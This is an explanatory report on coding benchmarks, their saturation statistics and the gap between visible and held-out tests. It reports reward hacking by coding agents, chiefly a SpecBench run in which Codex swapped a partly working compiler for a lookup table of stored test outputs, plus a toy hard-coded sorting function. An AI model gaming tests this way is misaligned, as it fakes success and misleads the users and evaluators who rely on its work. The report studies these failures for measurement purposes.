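# Saturated coding benchmarks and specification compliance: what a high test score still measures

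## What is a coding benchmark score meant to measure?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic procedure for checking the answers. AI developers run their models on it and publish the percentage of tasks solved. The best-known example is SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. A cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, came out in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that scores on this version became a standard part of new model announcements.

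Software suits benchmarking because a computer can check whether a program returns the right value, so grading thousands of submissions costs little. Most people who look at a score want to know whether the code does what its users need and whether the system that wrote it can program. The difference between passing the tests and having those abilities matters more once every strong system passes nearly all the tests, because the last few points can then come from shortcuts, remembered answers, faulty tests or the surrounding software.

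### The agent, the harness and the grader

A language model by itself only produces text. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until it submits code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's machine sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The prompt grows each time, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the program condenses the history when it gets too long.

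The *harness* (some authors write "scaffold") is everything in the tested system except the model: the prompts, the tools, the network access, the budget, and any search procedure that produces several candidate programs and picks one. Anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. SWE-bench's main leaderboard ranks these combined systems, from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. Its maintainers keep a separate "Bash Only" ranking for comparing the models themselves.

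The *specification* is the description of what the software must do, including what it plainly implies. It may be a long technical document or a two-line complaint. The *grader* is the tests and code that decide whether a submission passes. A typical test calls the program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The tests may not match the specification, since different people may have written them for different purposes.

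A pass rate is a share of tests on some benchmarks and a share of tasks on others. Suppose that a task comes with 100 tests and the agent's code passes 99. Its pass rate on the tests is 99%, but under an all-or-nothing rule the task counts as a failure. Chance plays a part too, because the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, from pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For an agent that solves a task in 75% of its attempts, three independent attempts give:

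- pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%
- pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

A score is hard to interpret unless you know how many attempts the model had at each problem. For coding, the most relevant figure is usually pass@1, the success rate on the first try.

### How a SWE-bench task is made and graded

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. Users there file *issues*, which report bugs or request features, and programmers respond with *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers may merge into the code. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying its fix, and dropped the task if no test went from failing to passing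 or if the software would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks.

The agent gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the project's code as it stood before the fix, on average 438,000 lines. It has to edit that code so that the problem goes away. It does not get the original human-written fix, the *gold patch*, which on average changes about 33 lines in one or two files. The grader applies the agent's edit to the old code and runs two groups of tests:

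- tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, which must now start passing;
- tests that passed both before and after the human fix, which must keep passing, as a check that the edit has not broken something else.

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The average task has 121 tests, but in 60% of tasks only one test must start passing for the bug to count as fixed. The other 40% have two or more such tests.

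OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench as one gauge of how far its models could act on their own, and enlisted 93 software developers to screen the tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue showed that kernS, a function that turns text into a formula, crashed on the text "(2\*x)/(x-1)". SymPy's developers fixed the bug and added one check, that the same text now yields the formula 2x/(x − 1). The reviewers gave this task the best mark for the clarity of its issue and for its tests. The mark for the tests reflected whether a correct fix might fail them. The new check would also accept a patch that recognised this one piece of text and returned a stored formula.

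The screening produced SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, though some faulty tests remained. Jimenez and colleagues had themselves cautioned that running tests is not enough to guarantee reliable code. The models' solutions were often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than the human ones.

### Three senses of "visible"

People call a test "visible" to an agent for three different reasons, and a safeguard against one may not address the others.

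The agent may be able to run the tests while it works, so it can write a draft, see which tests fail, change the code and try again. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work this way against one test suite, then grades the result on another that they never get. Tests whose contents or results the agent can use during its work are usually called *visible tests*, and tests used only for grading are called *held-out tests*. SWE-bench does not give the agent the grading tests, but those that must keep passing come largely from the project's existing suite, so an agent with a command line can often find them among the project's files and run them.

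Tests can also be visible because somebody has published them. SWE-bench takes its issues, gold patches and tests from public GitHub pages, so an agent with open network access might look them up. A benchmark whose tasks are published is a *public benchmark*, even if its tests are withheld during a run. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a harder benchmark of the same type, divides its 1,865 tasks into 731 public ones, 858 held-out ones and 276 from companies' private code. Scale AI uses "held-out" for whole tasks that it keeps back, whereas a held-out test in SpecBench belongs to a task the agent is already working on.

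Finally, the model may have seen the material in training, which researchers call *contamination* and which requires no network connection. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only a task's identification code, the model reproduced details of the issue and the gold patch word for word. Publication makes contamination likely but not certain. An issue filed after a model's training has ended cannot have been in its training data. Scale AI took its public tasks from projects whose licences impose strict conditions on reuse, reasoning that AI developers would probably leave such code out of their training data.

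SpecBench is about tests that an agent can run, while the disputes over SWE-bench are mostly about models training on published material. Withholding the tests keeps an agent from adjusting its code to the test results, and cutting off the network keeps it from looking up the fix, but neither step removes what a model has already memorised.

### Passing the tests and meeting the specification

*Specification compliance* is the degree to which software does what its specification requires, whether or not the tests check for it. A toy example shows how much compliance can differ from a test score. The specification is "Write a function that returns the numbers in a list in ascending order," and there are three visible tests.

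| Input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [5, 4] | [4, 5] |
| [7] | [7] |

An agent submits this:

```python
answers = {(3, 1, 2): [1, 2, 3], (5, 4): [4, 5], (7,): [7]}

def sort_numbers(numbers):
    return answers.get(tuple(numbers), [])
```

The function looks up its input in a table of three stored answers and returns an empty list for anything else. It passes every visible test. A held-out test uses a fourth input, [4, 2, 4]. The right answer is [2, 4, 4], but the function returns an empty list. The pass rate is 100% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out test, so the *visible-to-held-out gap*, the first rate minus the second, is 100 percentage points.

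Another agent submits a function that does sort but drops repeated numbers. It passes the three visible tests, because none contains a repeat, and fails on the fourth input by returning [2, 4]. The specification has no rule about repeats, but "the numbers in a list" plainly covers both fours. The two submissions have identical scores on both sets of tests, even though the first contains no sorting at all and the second has a bug that any programmer might introduce.

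Lookup tables of this sort also occur outside toy examples. Zhao and colleagues found one presented as a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Adding the fourth input to the suite would not prove a program correct, since there are infinitely many lists and a fifth might expose another error. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own held-out tests, which cannot prove that a program fully complies. Failing a correct test can show that a program breaks its specification, but passing only adds to the evidence that it complies.

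*Reward hacking* is the general term for raising a measured score in a way that does not serve the intended goal. The British economist Charles Goodhart raised the underlying concern in a 1975 article on monetary policy, where he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

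### From a score to an ability

Someone who concludes from a benchmark score that an agent is good at programming makes two inferences, one from passing the tests to meeting the specification, and another from meeting the specification to having the ability. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the general pattern as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports a conclusion I only together with assumptions A. Following Kane, a theorist of testing, they compare the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, since one faulty step can be enough to undermine the conclusion, however sound the others are.

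Passing tests shows that code meets its specification only if the tests cover what the specification requires and reject nothing it allows. The code also must not pass merely because it was fitted to those particular tests. In their account of prediction benchmarks, Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify generalising from a score to new cases of the same kind: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Software tests seldom resemble random draws, because programmers write them for the cases they thought of. In SWE-bench, the decisive test often checks for the bug that a programmer had just fixed.

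Inferring ability from code that meets its specification requires further assumptions. The agent must have worked out the solution instead of finding or recalling it. If the claim is about a model, the success must not be due to its harness. The tasks must also resemble the work the claim is about. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the Verified tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and that around 90% are fixes an experienced engineer could finish in under an hour. Even an honestly earned perfect score on these tasks would support only a fairly narrow claim about small, well-described repairs in well-known Python projects.

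A table of scores doesn't show which step has failed. The step from tests to specification fails with the lookup table, because the code passes the tests without meeting the specification. A gold patch recited from memory does fix the bug correctly, but it is poor evidence that the agent could have fixed a bug it had never seen. An *overly strict test*, which checks for a detail missing from the task description, causes the opposite error by failing code that complies.

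Psychologists faced the second step long before AI researchers did, because traits such as personality cannot be measured directly either. They call it a question of *construct validity*, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines for benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. In its review of 445 language-model benchmarks, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Correlations between benchmark scores can provide such evidence, including for coding benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates this with mathematics. Models that do well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another, and the two sets of scores should agree more closely with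 each other than with scores on history trivia. Otherwise, the benchmarks may be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

A score can also support some claims but not others. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that was for years the main benchmark for image recognition. When researchers rebuilt its test set with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed intact. ImageNet scores were thus a better guide to which model was ahead than to how often it would be wrong. A coding benchmark could be useful in the same way if the scores are far enough apart to rank the agents.

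## When does a test suite stop separating coding agents?

A ranking of coding agents is informative only if their scores differ by more than chance would produce. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when it can no longer reliably separate the best systems, but some use the word for other milestones, and a benchmark may reach one milestone without reaching the others.

### Human level, a fixed score, or a tie at the top

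Human performance is one such milestone. BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that draw on many software libraries, has a human baseline of 97%, and the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes models as still far below it. A human baseline shows how models compare with people, but not whether they still differ from each other. The best chess programs have been stronger than any human for years, but tournaments still rank them. Many benchmarks also lack a good human baseline.

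Other papers define saturation by a fixed score. *Vibe Coding* puts the "saturation band" at 95%, which scores on HumanEval and MBPP, two older sets of short programming exercises, reached by 2024–2025. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the number of tasks. Scores of 95% and 97% would be clearly different on 100,000 tasks, while 70% and 72% would not be on 100 tasks. The highest attainable score may also be below 100% if some tests reject correct code.

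*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are tied well below that level, the paper calls the benchmark *stagnated*, since a new kind of model may break the tie.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder rule. It dropped a benchmark as saturated if the normalised gap between the best and median models was below 0.05, which removed four of its 56 benchmarks. That suited a study correlating the rankings of 53 models, but it would not help someone choosing between the two best agents, because those two can be tied while the median model is far behind.

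### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1. It uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ (both as fractions) and the number of test items n:

- SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the gap between the two scores. R is the measured gap divided by SE. The index is 1 if the first and fifth models are tied, 0.37 if the gap is one standard error, and 0.02 if it is two. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.7 or more "high" and values of 0.9 or more "very high".

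The first line uses √n where the textbook formula has n. The benchmarks in the sample range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated. But with the square root, 500 tasks count as only about 22.

The choice of adjustment for test size makes a large difference for a single benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 systems on a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks. The best solved 99.4% and the fifth-best 95.6%. The formula gives an index of about 0.47, which counts as moderate. With the full n the index would be almost zero, and with no adjustment for test size it would be 0.97. Akhtar and colleagues found that the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same under these three settings (rank correlations of about 0.9 with the default), but only 18% to 23% of the benchmarks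 stayed in the same category when the setting changed. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring one saturated. It also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models tied at 30% produce a high index, as do five tied at 97%.

The sample consists of 60 text-based benchmarks, chosen mainly from AI developers' reports and highly cited papers. Of these, 29 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. In a regression that considered many properties together, two were most consistently associated with saturation:

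- **Age.** Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The share rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five years, though this simple trend was not statistically significant.
- **Test size.** Benchmarks with more items were less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula, since a larger n lowers the index for any given gap.

Keeping the test data private made no reliable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. It also didn't matter whether models chose from given answers or wrote their own, or whether the items followed a template. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant to saturation at first, but they were on average 16 months younger than the English-only ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which is some evidence that careful construction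 helps. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for any fixed benchmark, but a snapshot of leaderboards cannot establish the cause.

### From 2% to 97% in three years

Coding benchmarks have become outdated quickly. *Vibe Coding* reports the first and fifth scores below, and OpenAI reported the 33.2% at the launch of SWE-bench Verified. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists the official results for October 2024 and June 2025, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) gives the most recent score.

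| Date | Benchmark | System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | best result at launch | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) with tools | 49.0% |
| June 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Warp | 71.0% |
| June 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% |
| September 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | leading system | 97.0% |

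The rows differ in benchmark and harness as well as in model. The first row uses the full set of tasks, and later rows use the screened subset. GPT-4 scored 1.74% on the original benchmark without an agent harness, whereas later entries had one. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests on SWE-bench Verified, uses only 484 of the 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Some of the rise in scores therefore comes from better software around the models.

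In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks often require changes to several files. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026). A rise of similar size on Verified, from 33.2% to 95.0%, took nearly two years. In the same paper, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro because about 30% of the tasks appeared to be broken. The 99.4% on the repaired version of Pro is not directly comparable with scores on the original, because Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

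### Four tasks out of 500

An agent that scores 97.0% on Verified has solved 485 of the 500 tasks, and one that scores 96.2% has solved 481. A leaderboard would rank the first agent higher because of a four-task difference.

To see how much chance could contribute, treat the 500 tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √[p(1 − p)/n]:

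- for 97.0%: √(0.97 × 0.03 / 500) ≈ 0.76 percentage points
- for 96.2%: √(0.962 × 0.038 / 500) ≈ 0.86 percentage points
- for the difference between them: √(0.76² + 0.86²) ≈ 1.15 percentage points

The observed difference of 0.8 points is smaller than one standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to +3.0 points, so the data are compatible with either agent being better. The competitor would have to score about 94.5% or less for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even this threshold is optimistic for Verified, because nearly half of its 500 tasks come from Django and tasks from the same project resemble each other. They therefore provide less evidence about software in general than 500 independent tasks would.

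The top systems are also hard to separate on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 5 has a 95% interval of 98.4% to 99.8%, which overlaps with Claude Fable 5.1's interval of 98.0% to 99.6%. Dan and colleagues conclude that small score differences among the strongest systems are not differences in capability. A more cautious conclusion would be that the benchmark provides no good evidence of such differences, since overlapping intervals do not prove that two systems are equal.

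### Counting only the disagreements

The calculation above assumes that the two agents faced separate sets of tasks, but they usually face the same ones. A *paired comparison* makes use of this by looking only at the tasks where one agent succeeds and the other fails, since tasks that both solve or both fail give no evidence about which agent is better. If only agent A solves b of the n tasks and only agent B solves c, the difference between their scores is (b − c)/n.

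If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. With scores of 97.0% and 96.2%, b must exceed c by four, but the number of disagreements could be anything from 4 to 34:

| Only A solves | Only B solves | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
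|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 45% |
| 19 | 15 | 61% |

Readers cannot tell which case applies from the two scores alone, so a leaderboard has to publish each agent's result on every task. Pairing the results by task makes the comparison more sensitive when the agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, as in the first row. Even there, a four-task lead is not significant at the 5% level. The smallest result that reaches significance is six disagreements, all in favor of the same agent.

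*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied this test to submissions from 2023 to 2025 on the public leaderboard of Verified. The two leaders each solved 396 tasks (79.2%), including 18 that the other did not. Among the top thirty entries, the test separated none of the 29 neighbouring pairs. Entries further apart were often separable. Of all 435 pairs, 194 differed at the 5% level, though only 41 still did after a correction for the number of tests. On the full SWE-bench test set, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. A benchmark can therefore be saturated for one group of agents and still be useful for another.

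The ten best entries on Verified all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, which left 164 tasks to tell them apart. Deleting the tasks that every entry solves or every entry fails widens the score gaps but doesn't make the entries easier to separate, because those tasks never affected the paired test. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on 209 tasks that still divided the top twenty, the gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbouring entries were separable.

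These entries were tied at around 79%, far below any plausible ceiling, so Akhtar and colleagues would call the benchmark stagnated at that point. Later scores support the distinction. An agent that solves 97% of the same 500 tasks fails only 15, so it must solve at least 36 of the 51 tasks that none of the top ten had solved.

Hickey ran into the extreme case in *SaltBench* (2026), which studies how a coding agent's work changes when it has to write a formal specification and verify its code against it. Before testing that method, Hickey ran two control arms, groups of runs without it, on 15 tasks from Verified with Claude Sonnet 5. Both arms solved the same 13 tasks and failed the same two, so b and c were both zero. The comparison gave no information about which arm was better, and Hickey abandoned SWE-bench without running the arms that used the method.

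This result does not prove the two arms were equivalent. If they disagreed on 18% of such tasks, a sample of 15 would still show no disagreement about one time in twenty. The true success rate may also have been higher than 13 in 15, because the agents reached their 40-call limit on both failed tasks.

### How a ceiling compresses differences

Suppose that both agents easily solve 480 of the 500 tasks and that ten are impossible for both. Of the remaining ten, agent A solves five and agent B solves one. A solves five times as many of the only tasks that can separate the two agents, yet their scores are 97.0% and 96.2%.

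Many statistical models of tests use odds, the ratio of successes to failures, because percentages squeeze together near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5. An agent that starts at 97% and improves its odds by the same factor reaches only 98%. On 500 tasks, the first improvement is 3.2 times the standard error of an unpaired difference, but the second is only about as large as its standard error, because the gap between scores shrinks faster than chance variation near 100%.

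On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% of the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 94.9%. The gap was much wider on the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues had set apart as hard, where Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30. The two scored about the same on the other 591. Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower overall score than Gemini, at 93.2%, but solved 45 of the hard tasks. A task counted as hard if at least two of five model families failed on it, and picking tasks by the failures of current models can exaggerate the differences between them. Even so, the hard tasks did not separate the top four systems from one another.

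A ceiling also limits how far a better agent can get ahead. Claude Opus 5 fails four of the 642 tasks. A flawless competitor would win those four and lose none, but the McNemar test gives a 12.5% chance of a split this uneven between equally good agents. No agent could therefore show on a single run of this benchmark that it is better than Opus 5. In another part of SaltBench, the plain agent solved all 12 formal verification tasks, so the new method could not have done better, and Hickey did not run it there either.

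### Why more runs do not solve the problem

Averaging several runs of each agent removes some of the noise. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks, once per combination. Task difficulty explained 32% of the variation in success and failure, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Almost all the rest was unexplained variation between tasks and runs, including luck.

Repeated runs can show as precisely as anyone likes which agent does better on a benchmark's own tasks, but they only partly reduce the uncertainty about how an agent would score on the larger pool those tasks came from. For example, an agent that always solves 95% of the tasks in a large pool, solves another 4% half the time and never solves the last 1% has an expected score of 97%. With one run on each of 500 tasks from that pool, the standard error is 0.76 points. Ten runs per task reduce it to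 0.63, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.62, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which 500 tasks happened to be in the benchmark. Only adding more tasks can reduce that part.

But a precise answer to that question may still be of little use, because repeated runs average out only the errors that vary from run to run. If agent A's four-task lead consists of four fixes that its model memorised in training, a hundred runs would measure that lead very precisely, but it would still reflect memorisation. A test that wrongly rejects a correct solution will likewise reject it in every run.

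A benchmark can also separate models clearly without measuring what it was meant to measure. Desai and colleagues removed the saturated benchmarks before examining what the others measured. BBQ, a set of questions meant to detect social bias, was among those that remained. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

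## What do hidden tests show when every agent passes the visible ones?

A test suite that every strong agent passes cannot rank those agents, but their programs may still differ in quality. Grading the same programs with further tests that the agents have never seen can reveal those differences. SpecBench, released in May 2026, does this for large programs written from scratch. Zhao and colleagues, who created it, work at Weco AI, the company that developed AIDE, one of the search methods in the experiments.

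### Two test suites for each program

In each task, the agent builds a complete program. The smallest is a parser for JSON, a common data format, and the largest is a kernel, the core of an operating system. The agent gets a specification in plain language and a skeleton of empty functions to fill in. Each task also has a reference program, which the agent does not get. Its length measures the task's size.

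| Task | Language | Lines in reference program | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON parser | Python | 1,500 | 45 | 178 |
| Spreadsheet engine | Python | 10,000 | 34 | 90 |
| SQL database | C | 30,000 | 15 | 11 |
| C compiler | C | 50,000 | 46 | 299 |
| Operating-system kernel | C | 110,000 | 36 | 38 |

Each visible test checks one feature, while most held-out tests combine features. In the C compiler task, for example, one visible test might check loops and another might check *structs*, records that hold several values. A held-out test might then read the fields of a struct inside a loop. Zhao and colleagues intend the held-out tests to add nothing to the specification, so a program that implements the specification should pass both suites. The reference programs do, which shows that a single program can satisfy all the tests, but not how often a competent programmer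 would write such a program from the specification alone.

The benchmark's main result is the visible-to-held-out gap, the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. If all agents score close to 100% on the visible tests, the gap is essentially the share of held-out tests they fail, and ranking agents by gap gives the same order as ranking them by held-out score. When visible scores are lower, the two rankings can differ a lot. A program that doesn't work at all fails both suites and has a gap of zero, as happened in some of the C compiler runs. A small gap is therefore a good result only if the held-out score is high.

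Some gap would appear even if no agent tried to exploit the tests, because a test that combines features is harder to pass. If a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, it has a 95% chance of passing a test of one feature but only a 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% chance of passing a test that needs five. Zhao and colleagues call the difference the reward hacking gap, though *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that it measures differences in test outcomes, not directly observed hard-coding or test tampering.

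### Coding agents inside a search loop

The experiments used three coding agents. OpenAI's Codex ran GPT-5.2-Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.6. OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with models from many companies, ran DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

A second program, the outer search, runs each agent again and again. It picks an existing version of the program, lets the agent work on it, runs the visible tests and uses the score to choose what to do next. Zhao and colleagues compare three ways of searching:

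- AIDE builds a tree of versions. It starts with several drafts, then has the agent debug or improve one of them, and it can return to an older branch.
- Linear search has the agent revise a single version over and over.
- Autoresearch also follows a single chain, but it keeps the best version found so far.

The published software has settings for runs of 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps. The agent had up to ten minutes per step, or twenty for compilers. The held-out tests also run after each step, but their results go only into the researchers' logs.

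The search method affected the gap less than the model did, and longer searches did not reliably reduce it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that when the visible tests mainly reward finishing single features, further search can leave the gap as it is or widen it. This is because once a version passes all the visible tests, its score gives no information about its remaining faults. A version that would pass 90% of the held-out tests gets the same score as one that would pass 40%, so the search has no basis for favouring the better one.

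Weco AI has a commercial interest in how such searches perform, and SpecBench shares three of its four authors with the original AIDE paper. There is no sign that these ties made the results more flattering, and AIDE produced the most embarrassing failure in the study.

### Similar visible scores, different held-out scores

The agents had similarly high scores on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied more. Smaller models had larger gaps between the two scores. Even Claude Code, running what was then Anthropic's strongest model, had gaps of 43 to 48 points. If the visible score is near 100%, a gap of that size means the program fails almost half of the held-out tests.

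Zhao and colleagues go further and claim that every model saturates the visible tests on every task, which may be true of averages or of the best runs but is not true of every run. Some AIDE runs on the C compiler task ended with programs that did not work. In another, the agent wrote a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests, and the score came close to perfect only after the agent gave up on compiling.

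The comparison between models has further weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues relate the gap to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law, medicine and history. Answering exam questions is very different from building a database, so MMLU is a weak measure of the relevant ability. They also divide the models into stronger and weaker groups by SWE-bench score. SWE-bench is closer to the task, but most of its problems are small repairs to existing code. The weaker models also tended to run in OpenCode, a different harness from those used for the two commercial flagships, and this may explain part of the difference.

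The agents may not have done equal amounts of work either. A Codex run cost about $51 on average and a Claude Code run about $3, though both took about an hour and a half. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the price per token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge. With a sixteenfold difference in cost, it would also help to know how many tokens each agent used.

### Does the gap grow with the size of the program?

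The paper's main finding is that gaps grow with code size. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gaps, the level that nine out of ten runs do not exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (their abstract gives 28). The kernel's reference program is 73 times as long as the JSON parser's, which corresponds to a rise of about 50 points.

Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). If the line was fitted to one point per task, a 95% confidence interval for the slope would run from roughly 7 to 47 points per tenfold increase. A trend probably exists, but the data fit it too loosely to predict the gap on a particular project. The 90th percentile describes bad runs rather than typical ones, and a few extreme cases can move it considerably.

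The trend also does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger tasks differ from the smaller ones in programming language. Seven of the nine tasks below 10,000 lines are in Python, while all nine tasks of 25,000 lines or more are in C or Go. C requires programmers to manage memory by hand, which allows errors that are rare in Python.

Test density changes even more, from one visible test for every 33 lines of reference code in the JSON parser to one for every 3,000 or so in the kernel. An agent building the kernel therefore gets far less feedback on each part of its program. The larger gaps could come from the length of the task, the thin testing, or both. Separating these effects would require tasks of the same size with different numbers of visible tests.

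### The lookup table that beat a compiler

A compiler normally splits the source code into symbols, works out the structure of the program and then generates machine instructions for each part. In one AIDE run, Codex first wrote a 7,900-line compiler that did this and passed about half of the visible tests.

Codex then ran the visible test programs through GCC, a widely used C compiler already installed on the computer, and stored what each one printed in a table of 2,900 lines. When the new "compiler" received a program, it computed a *hash* of the source code, a short fingerprint that identifies a text, and looked up the hash in the table. It then produced a few instructions that printed the stored output, without analysing the source code.

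| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE ranks versions by their visible score, so it discarded a partly working compiler in favor of the lookup table, which could not compile any new input. If AIDE had ranked by held-out score, it would have kept the real compiler, but the held-out tests would then have influenced the search and would no longer have been a fair test of the result.

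The two versions also show why the visible score can mislead readers about progress. It rose by 44 points, which would suggest that a half-finished compiler had become nearly perfect, while the share of held-out tests passed fell from 43% to zero.

### SQL features that did not work together

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Zhao and colleagues sorted the agents' programs into genuine solutions, programs with gaps in unusual cases, deliberate exploits, and programs whose features worked separately but not together. The last problem, which they call *feature isolation*, was the most common failure. Weaker models produced more of these failures and fewer genuine solutions.

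Their main example is a database that understands SQL, the standard language for querying tables of data. A user might want to know which departments have more than five employees:

```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

JOIN combines each employee's record with their department's record. GROUP BY then groups the combined records by department name, and HAVING keeps the groups with more than five members. The code for GROUP BY must be able to look up departments.name, a column that is not in the employees table and is available only through JOIN. A well-designed database keeps one record of the available columns, which all parts of the program share.

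The agents often wrote separate code for each command. Each piece passed the visible tests for its own command because those tests did not require it to use another piece's results. When a held-out query combined the commands, the code for GROUP BY could not find the columns that JOIN had introduced. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones.

No small fix will repair a program like this if each command represents tables differently. The agent would have to redesign the database around a shared record, and a visible score of 100% gives it no reason to do so. A programmer who thought about how people use databases would have planned for such queries from the start.

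The example is convincing as an explanation, but its 35% figure is imprecise. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points. The figure also cannot be a simple share of those tests, since three passes would give 27% and four would give 36%. Zhao and colleagues may have weighted the tests or averaged several runs. If the 11 tests were a random sample of realistic queries, four passes would be compatible with a true success rate from 11% to 69%.

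### Showing the agents more tests

If agents fail on combined features because no visible test combines them, adding visible tests that do should help. Zhao and colleagues tried this while keeping the held-out suite fixed. They compared three visible suites: the original, a larger one that included combinations, and a still larger one whose combinations were about as difficult as those in the held-out tests.

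Letting the agent see tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the SQL database, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed it on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues infer that more tests help an agent that is capable of the work but lacks feedback, and that they can widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right.

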